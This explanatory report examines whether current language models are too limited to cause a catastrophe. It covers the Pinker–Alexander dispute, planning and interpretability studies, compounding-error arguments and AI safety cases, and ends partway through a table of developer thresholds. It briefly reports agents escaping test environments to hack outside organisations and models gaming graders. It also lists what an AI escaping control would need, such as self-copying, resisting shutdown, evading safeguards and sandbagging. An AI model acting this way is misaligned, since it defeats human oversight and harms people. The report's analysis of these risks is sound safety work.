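# Are Current Language Models Too Simple to Cause a Catastrophe? The Dispute over AI Ability and Moving Goalposts

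## What exactly is in dispute?

Language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are computer systems that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text. People disagree about whether these systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. Some researchers and public intellectuals hold that the models lack the abilities a catastrophe would require. Others hold that the models already have some of those abilities or soon will. Each side also accuses the other of changing its standards when events go against it.

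Most of the dispute appears in an exchange in autumn 2026 between Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport and most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander then published a reply to Pinker's arguments and called his public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker (2026) answered at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and repeated his case on 27 November on a podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). They disagree about how capable the models are and can become. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, while Alexander holds that each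 generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last and that the next ones will be too. They also disagree about who has been wrong before. Alexander listed doubts that Pinker had voiced in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Pinker pointed to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, and noted that its "modal", or most likely, year was about six weeks away.

Both had already had this argument in June 2022, in an email discussion of GPT-3, then a leading model. Aaronson (2022) recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

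Pinker has since moved closer to Alexander's position. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, relayed an account of the September letter in which Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become, and takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. But he rejects the extinction scenario and sees no use in talking about it. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. Because they disagree about extinction, Pinker wants careful safety engineering under independent oversight, while Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow development.

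### From predicting text to taking actions

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of thing a language model is. It is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about the world into it by hand. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, the writer Robert Wright described how the school that hoped to build AI from formal rules lost out, and with it the prospect of a program that people could understand by reading it. Because engineers cannot look up a model's abilities in its code, people have to test for them or argue about them based on how the model was made.

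A language model is first trained to predict text, which software cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). The network takes in a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. If *p* is the probability the model gave that token, the penalty is −ln *p*. After "The capital of France is", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and a model that gives it 0.01 gets about 4.6. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

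People who call a model glorified auto-complete have this stage in mind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the British magazine *Prospect*, replies that humans also predict the next word when they speak. *Prospect* counters that linguists would disagree. Both remarks leave out what developers do next.

After the first stage, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or a program that checks whether code runs correctly. Training then makes the sequences of tokens that earned high scores more probable. The model still produces one token at a time, but it is now trained to get a high score rather than to match what a human author wrote. It can therefore discover methods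 that appear in none of the texts it started from, including methods that score well without doing what people wanted. A true description of one stage can thus mislead people about the finished system, which is roughly the complaint in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026).

An agent is a language model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal. This requires only modest extra machinery. The model writes a command in an agreed format, an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes the next command. The loop runs until the task is done or someone stops it. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* points out that an AI that can browse, run code and pursue a task with little supervision has far more opportunities to do something its makers did not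 expect than one that only answers questions. Agents can also start further agents to share the work. Singal observes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the result looks something like a human organisation that runs much faster.

A chatbot and an agent may use the same neural network. A statement about what "the model" can do is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says which tools it has, how long it may run and how many copies work together. Two people can give honest but incompatible reports of the same model if one has seen it in a chat window and the other has seen hundreds of copies working together.

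### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls language models too limited to be dangerous, or who denies it, may be talking about any of these claims:

- Today's models cannot cause a catastrophe.
- No system of this type ever could.
- The danger lies in successors, so the limits of today's models settle little.

Tests and incidents bear most directly on what today's models can do. Researchers can set a model a dangerous task, or a harmless one that needs the same skills, and see how far it gets. A developer who relies on the result to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it, or its user, tried. The argument includes users because a model with no aims of its own might still help a person who has terrible ones. These findings also go out of date, so what testers learned about GPT-3 in 2022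 does not settle what the GPT-6 models of 2026 can do.

Anyone who claims that no system of this type could ever cause a catastrophe must explain why the limit lies in the design and will survive more training, more computing power and better tools. A list of failures is not enough. They must also define the type. If "this type" means a network that only predicts text, the claim might be true but cover few of the systems that companies now sell, since those have gone through reinforcement learning and work with tools. If it means any system that contains a language model, the claim is much stronger, and each new technique that developers add could prove it false.

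The claim about successors is a forecast based on trends in ability and on expectations about whether people will learn to control what they build. Alexander's main argument is that whatever produced the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-6 will go on to produce GPT-7, 8 and 9, and that nobody has a compelling reason to place the ceiling just below human level. A weakness that persisted through several generations would be evidence of a ceiling, but no test of a current model can refute the forecast outright, which is part of what irritates its opponents. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, objects in Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" draw attention away from the technology already in use.

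If no language model could ever cause a catastrophe, then today's models cannot. The reverse does not follow, because later models might be dangerous even if today's are harmless. A person could also believe that language models will never be dangerous but that their successors will be, provided those successors work on a different principle.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, combines these views. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.) In September 2026 he wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he gave as his reason that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes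 that after his warning had spread, Hubinger himself distinguished this danger from the risk posed by existing models, which he called low. Because he called that risk low rather than impossible, he accepts only a weaker form of the claim about today's models, and he rejects outright the claim that no such system could ever cause a catastrophe.

Pointing to a chatbot's silly mistake does not answer Hubinger, because his "more than 10%" is a forecast about future systems. Readers also misunderstand the forecast if they apply it to the app on their phone. Other risk warnings concern present systems. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) relies mainly on events of the preceding summer, when agents from OpenAI and other companies got out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. Evidence that those agents were clumsy would weaken Futrelle's case but have little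 effect on Hubinger's.

### Critics, sceptics and goalposts

The word "critic" is also ambiguous, because people use it for both sides. An "AI critic" may be Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who thinks the technology is heading towards overwhelming power. It may also be Emily Bender, a linguist who complains in *Prospect* that news coverage is credulous towards industry insiders and confines other experts to a "sceptics box". *Prospect* groups "doomers" like Yudkowsky with the industry's boosters, on the ground that both proclaim how powerful the technology is.

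In this report, a risk critic is someone who argues that AI development could lead to catastrophe, including human extinction. A capability sceptic is someone who believes that language models lack, or will not gain, the abilities needed for catastrophic harm. Alexander and Hubinger are risk critics. Pinker has long been sceptical, though the label fits him less well than it did in 2022, given the concessions in the September letter.

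Plenty of people fit neither term. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, but he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is a "made-up" risk, about as pressing as an alien landing. The philosopher Dan Williams, in Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, expects AI to bring a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time. Neither doubts that the models are able, but both doubt that ability leads to extinction, which is a separate argument about motives, opportunities and human defences.

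Others fear harms that don't require machines to rebel. Prospect lists disinformation, attacks on essential internet services and, with some doubt about how practical it would be, help with building biological weapons. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, a guest of Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, worries that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI while the public grows weaker, and supports a pause in development for that reason. Casper is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence causing extinction. Because people fear different outcomes, surveys of their concern can be hard to interpret. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question combines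 extinction with loss of control, so the answers don't show how many of these researchers expect each.

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success or failure after the result is known, to protect one's view from that result. Chess shows how hard it can be to judge whether someone has done this. According to *Prospect*, early AI researchers considered the ability to play chess a good hallmark of human-like intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, a victory *Prospect* describes as number-crunching by a machine built for one job. An AI enthusiast will say that people dropped the standard once a machine had met it. A sceptic will answer that the match showed that the standard was bad, and that keeping it would have been foolish.

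Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts. Risk critics direct the charge at people who said a model could never do some task and then, when a model did it, called the task unimportant. The risk critic Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, used "Ah how the goalposts have moved" in *AI #189* as the heading for an item on how soon powerful AI might arrive. Capability sceptics direct the charge at people who forecast disaster and then push back the date. Pinker's remark about *AI 2027* leans that way, since he drily adds that its median dates were "somewhat longer" than its most likely year. Whether the longer dates count as moving the goalposts depends on when they were published, and in any case the scenario sets the extinction itself in mid-2030.

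Openly changing one's mind differs from moving the goalposts. When Pinker admitted that he had underestimated language models, he kept his old standard and accepted that they had met it.

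## Why do sceptics say language models are too simple to be dangerous?

Capability sceptics tend to argue from how a language model works to what it cannot do. Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches management at the University of Tunis, does this explicitly in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He grants that current models are powerful and opaque, but calls them narrow statistical artefacts that lack the properties a catastrophe would need. He lists three things that nobody had observed by November 2025: sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that resists every attempt to correct it.

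To make this argument, a sceptic has to show that the way language models work rules out some ability, and that a catastrophe requires that ability. Most of the published dispute is about the first claim.

### They only predict the next word

The best-known version of the argument dates from 2021, when GPT-3 was the leading model. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) was written by Emily Bender, the linguist who complained of the "sceptics box", with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others. They start from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as spellings, with meanings. They argue that training data contain only the forms, so a model that learns from them never gets access to meaning. Readers find sense in the output because they habitually ask what an author meant, even when there is no author. Bender and her colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because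 it strings together word sequences according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". They also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of understanding and found that models of the time had relied on those cues to score well.

Bender's view has hardly changed. In February 2026 she repeated in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) that the models only manipulate form. In their book, published in Spain as *La estafa de la IA*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna see no reason to expect an apocalypse. In November, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said warnings of doom and promises of utopia are the same story because both present the product as all-powerful, which helps to sell it.

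Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. That may be right about the word "intelligent", but it makes the sceptics' argument less reassuring. If a system could do a task flawlessly while understanding nothing, its lack of understanding doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail. It also matters little to the victim of a cyberattack whether the attacker understood the code.

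The usual reply is that a model trained on a simple objective can still learn a complicated mechanism. Natural selection favours only traits that help organisms leave descendants, yet it produced brains. Similarly, training a network to predict text reinforces any internal procedure that improves the predictions, however complicated. Researchers can partly check this by looking inside the network.

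Rhyme is a convenient test of whether a model plans ahead. The last word of a couplet has to rhyme with the first line and fit everything before it, so a system that looked only one word ahead would often reach the end without a suitable word. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended "had to grab it". The model ended its second line with "rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" was already present at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They then inserted a planned word of their own choosing into 25 other poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. They found signs of planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

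Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, later looked for planning in smaller, open models. By their strict standard, an internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. They had models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", the model must already represent a word like "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion adjustable numbers. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word reduced success on the "an" sentences, and amplifying them fivefold where a model had failed raised success sharply. In couplets, the models often chose a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

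A language model can store information about a coming word without using it to plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the network's state at the line break in the larger models of three families, which had up to 70 billion adjustable numbers. When they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of attempts at the most sensitive layer. The other models still based their rhyme on the rhyme word in the first line. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that how far a model looks ahead varies with the task, and that the most recent tokens have the strongest influence on the next one.

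The strongest evidence comes from a larger system, Claude. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is 8, and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced a pattern for "spider" inside the network with one for "ant", the answer became 6. When they removed all patterns of this kind, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

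Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in how capable Claude appears. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes its method as approximate and mostly limited to concepts that a single token can express. The result supports part of Bender's case, because if a model can write fluently with its reasoning machinery removed, fluent text is poor evidence of reasoning. But it also means that a network that began as a text predictor can contain such machinery. Planning a line of verse, which is about eight words long, does not show whether that machinery can plan much further ahead.

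### Errors compound

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and ran AI research at Meta, has a more mathematical objection. In talks from 2023 onwards, he argued that a model producing one token after another has some chance *e* of going wrong at each step. Its chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is then (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as the answer grows. He concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

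| Errors per step that nobody corrects | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the assumptions that steps fail independently, that the error rate stays the same, and that every error is fatal. The last assumption is the weakest. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and rewrite the line. Suppose it makes an error at one step in a hundred but corrects nine errors in ten. Uncorrected errors then occur at one step in a thousand, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time instead of almost never. Many "errors" are also harmless, since there is usually more than one good way to finish a sentence.

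Meyerson and colleagues (2025) tested error correction on a very long task in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a small model for one move at a time, repeated each request several times, and accepted an answer once it had a clear lead over the others. The system made every move correctly. However, the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the experiment shows that checking can stop errors from compounding but gives little evidence about whether a model would organise the checking itself.

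The records of agents on software tasks support LeCun more than his critics usually admit. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that success fell roughly exponentially with the length of the task, as it would if the failure rate were constant throughout the task. This matches the shape of LeCun's curve fairly well. But his claim that the problem could not be fixed did not hold up, because the failure rate kept falling, and time horizons grew from minutes in 2023 to a working day or more in 2026.

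An exponential decline in success on longer tasks still limits what an unattended agent can do. If an agent completes eight-hour tasks half the time and the pattern holds, it completes 40-hour tasks about 3% of the time. Whether that rate is reassuring depends on what happens when the agent fails. Someone who can run the agent a hundred times without getting caught has about a 96% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

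### They lack a world model, memory, reasoning and planning

LeCun also argues that the leading AI systems lack abilities that a house cat has. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he reasoned that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, and some ability to reason and plan. He held that the AI systems had none of these, and seemed to reason only because they had memorised so much.

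Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to build what he thinks is missing. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes the company's stated aims, which repeat almost every item on the list. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still arguing that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

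In a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, Yann LeCun applied the argument to catastrophe. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he called language models very limited and not a viable route to human-like intelligence. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not within three years. He thinks only machines that surpass people could cause the dangers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of, and he considers large-scale AI cyberattacks and bioterrorism unrealistic in the short term.

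The Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, gives a more detailed version from a 2026 interview. When asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommend walking because it is close, without accounting for the need to get the car there. LeCun takes this as a sign that the models cannot simulate the results of an action, and so cannot plan by comparing possible futures. He says that when a model writes out its reasoning, it is choosing the text that sounds most like a good plan.

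LeCun also has some results for his alternative, a design that learns to predict abstract descriptions of what will happen next instead of words or pixels. 鉅亨網 reports that one such model, with only 15 million adjustable numbers, succeeded in 96% of trials on a simple control task. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, which claims that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If these results hold up, there is a more efficient way to learn about the physical world, but they don't show how much a language model can do without it.

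The evidence supports some items on the list better than others. On world models, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has long argued that predicting text well requires learning about the world the text describes. Ma and Rui summarise a small-scale demonstration in which earlier researchers trained networks on records of the board game Othello. The researchers found that the networks had formed an internal representation of the board, and that altering it changed the networks' moves. But a board of 64 squares is far simpler than a real setting such as a kitchen. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, infers from language models' strange mistakes that any world models they have are unlike ours.

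LeCun's argument about memory is stronger. A model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn from a conversation as a person would. An agent can compensate by keeping notes in files and reading them later. This is clumsy, but human organisations also rely on written records to preserve what individual staff may not remember. As for reasoning, the spider experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat what they have stored, because a conclusion that appeared nowhere in the text determined the answer.

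The setting matters most for planning. An agent at a command line does not always need to predict the result of an action, because it can act and see what happens. This works well when attempts take little effort and can be undone, as in most programming, but badly when they do not, as in driving a lorry or running a laboratory. LeCun accepts something close to this. 鉅亨網 reports that he would leave code, mathematics and paperwork to language models and give physical prediction to a world model. Much of the work of breaking into a computer network is reading and writing code, so his objections, even if they are all correct, apply more to robots than to cyberattacks.

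### They recombine what people have written

Many sceptics accept that the models are useful but deny that they produce anything new. Bender told El Español that the machine remixes text. Good evidence supported a version of this claim. Mitchell wrote in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Its makers had apparently trained it on some of the answers. El Louadi wrote that people came up with every major new AI design between 2023 and 2025.

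Mathematics is a cleaner test than programming because an open problem has no answer to memorise. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method multiplies two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns in about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually, at which point multiplying two matrices would take roughly as many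 steps as reading them.

OpenAI's AI-generated proof put the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof's two parts. In October the company published a faster method, which outside researchers have since re-proved. On 24 November it added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.25 means about a fifth as many operations as an exponent of 2.37.

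A system that only reproduced the most common opinion in its training data would have answered 2. The proof uses definitions and techniques that people invented, but so does nearly every proof by a human mathematician. If "recombination" includes proofs like this one, then saying that models only recombine does not rule out any particular ability.

Sceptics can better fall back on the argument that success in mathematics may not carry over to other tasks. Mathematical work can be checked unusually reliably, so a system can produce many attempts and keep one that passes. Few tasks outside mathematics and software allow this. A new proof is therefore weak evidence that a model could run a covert organisation or get a biological procedure to work in a real laboratory, though it is strong evidence against the broader claim that models cannot produce anything new.

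### Reasoning collapses on harder puzzles

By 2025 developers were selling "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested how much this helps. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, a checker-jumping game, a river crossing, and a stack of blocks to rearrange. A simulator checked every move. They compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models that reasoned at length with versions that did not, generally giving each version 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

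Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither could solve the hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning version of Claude solved five disks, which take 31 moves, almost every time, but never solved ten disks, which take 1,023. It was more troubling that the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, although they had room to write more, and that giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to follow it, hardly helped.

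A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed an Anthropic model as co-author. Lawsen later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but some of its points were serious. The Apple team had marked models as failing river crossings that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three. The list of moves for the largest Hanoi puzzles was also longer than a model could output. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution, models that had failed at the list could write it.

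The length limit explains only part of the collapse. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, and the models had 64,000. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles. When all the river crossings were solvable, models handled more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi they still stumbled at around eight disks, even when allowed to work in stages. Some of the collapse therefore came from how Apple set the test, and some from a real weakness at carrying out a long routine without mistakes. The compounding formula predicts that weakness, since a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete all 1,023 without a mistake only 36% of the time.

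In practice, a model that can run code avoids this weakness, because a program of a few lines solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. A person who had to list a thousand moves from memory would also want to use a computer.

Current models do much better than earlier ones on puzzles for which nobody has given them a method. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments and leading models scored below 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The thirty-point gap shows how much a result can depend on the software around the model.

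Language models are still brittle. The Yale Review cites another Apple experiment, in which an arithmetic problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. The size was irrelevant, but details like this made all the tested models do substantially worse. Mitchell calls the overall pattern "jagged intelligence". In people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar ones, but in these systems it often doesn't. It is therefore equally risky to trust a model with a simple job because it wrote a brilliant proof and to assume it can't do something dangerous because it made a silly mistake.

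### Does danger require understanding?

Even if the sceptics are right that language models don't understand text, the models could still cause harm, and some of the best examples come from the sceptics themselves. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in 2021 that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment forums with convincing posts, so that newcomers would feel surrounded by like-minded people. They also recalled a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them". In both cases the harm comes from people believing the text and acting on it, which doesn't require the software to understand anything.

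LeCun considers language models inherently unsafe. 鉅亨網 reports that he told an interviewer that nobody can make them reliable and that letting them act has consequences nobody can predict. He mentioned coding agents that had wiped a user's drive. A system can be too limited to threaten humanity and still too unreliable to trust with a computer. But a commenter on Slashdot's report of his cat comparison pointed out that a coronavirus is much dumber than a cat. A system's limits are reassuring only if the harm stays small, and that depends as much on what people connect the system to as on how clever it is.

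A virus can cause a catastrophe without understanding anything, because it copies itself and its victims spread it. Other routes to catastrophe require more understanding. A system that tried to keep control of a country against human resistance would have to anticipate its opponents' actions, so a weak model of the world would be a serious handicap. A person who wanted help with a single difficult step in making a weapon would need much less from the same system, because the person could supply the purpose, the physical work and most of the common sense.

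## What would a model have to be able to do to cause a catastrophe?

The claim that a model is too simple to be dangerous doesn't specify what the model is too simple to do. Engineers in other hazardous fields address such questions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in the setting where people will use it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to AI from its use in six British industries. The paper gives thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. A developer would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe over a set period of use is below some limit, such as 0.1%.

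"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that its system won't cause a catastrophe. In an inability argument, the developer has to show that the system couldn't cause one in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer claims only that the system couldn't cause one given the monitoring and restrictions around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it reliably won't. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have already proved credible. The claim that language models are too simple to cause a catastrophe is an inability argument, but people usually make it without the evidence such an argument needs.

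### What an inability argument has to show

The claim that a model is too simple to cause a catastrophe means that every route to catastrophe requires at least one ability that the model lacks and nobody else can supply. A model's inability to hold a pipette, for example, does not rule out a catastrophe if its user can hold one. An opponent can refute the claim by finding just one route on which no necessary ability is missing.

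The three properties El Louadi says are missing do not meet this standard. They matter if we fear that AI will take control by itself, but a terrorist who wants technical advice does not need a model to have any of them.

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could support the argument that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A red team, which thinks like an attacker, lists the ways users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that any system capable of the real thing could also do. The developer trains the model to do these tasks, for example on human demonstrations, and checks that it still fails. The training matters because a model may have an ability that it does not show when simply asked.

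This procedure assumes that the extra training brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model stays incapable for as long as people use it, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies. Clymer and colleagues consider the last assumption hard to defend, because someone may later connect the model to better software than the red team had.

A model's failure on a test is therefore less reassuring if the test often misses the ability it is meant to detect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that the test would miss the ability 30% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 7%, which is still 70 times the 0.1% limit. If the test misses the ability only 1% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.25%.

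According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases will probably argue that a model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. If models keep improving, they will eventually have those abilities, and developers would then have to argue that the models are controlled or trustworthy. There were no established methods for doing so when the paper was published.

### Four routes and what they require

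A model could help someone make a biological weapon by supplying knowledge they lack, including help when laboratory work goes wrong. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with other resources. A model that only repeats textbooks gives little uplift to an expert and perhaps not much to a novice, since novices tend to get stuck on practical problems. Anyone arguing that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe this way has to show that some obstacle remains which the model cannot help its user overcome.

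**Large cyberattacks.** Here the model can do much more of the work itself. It has to find flaws that the software's makers don't know about, write programs that exploit them, and combine several such steps into an attack on a defended target. It also has to work at scale. A model that can do what one skilled hacker does becomes much more dangerous if someone can run thousands of copies and the attacks don't need much human attention.

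**AI acting beyond human control** requires more abilities than any other route. The system would have to pursue a goal through many steps without direction, get money and computing power, copy itself to other machines, and resist attempts to shut it down. It would also have to get past its safeguards, and perhaps perform badly on purpose in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Even with these abilities, it would act this way only if it were disposed to or someone told it to.

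A model would need fewer abilities if people gave it some of what it would otherwise have to take. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes AI that people rely on heavily and that already has extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system would need only a "moderate" ability to act alone and deceive people. Anthropic thinks this applies first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

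**Automating AI research.** Faster AI research could contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, by producing models with the abilities the other routes require before people can prepare for them. To speed up the whole research process and not just the coding, a model would have to be good enough at choosing useful experiments, writing and running the code, and interpreting the results.

Besides these four routes, AI might help with nuclear weapons or large-scale political manipulation. An argument that models can't cause a catastrophe applies only to the routes it covers.

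### Where the developers draw the line

The main developers have written down capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and has two levels. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them even during development. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) defines "critical capability levels" and also "tracked" levels for less extreme risks. An update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the tracked levels.

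| Route | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
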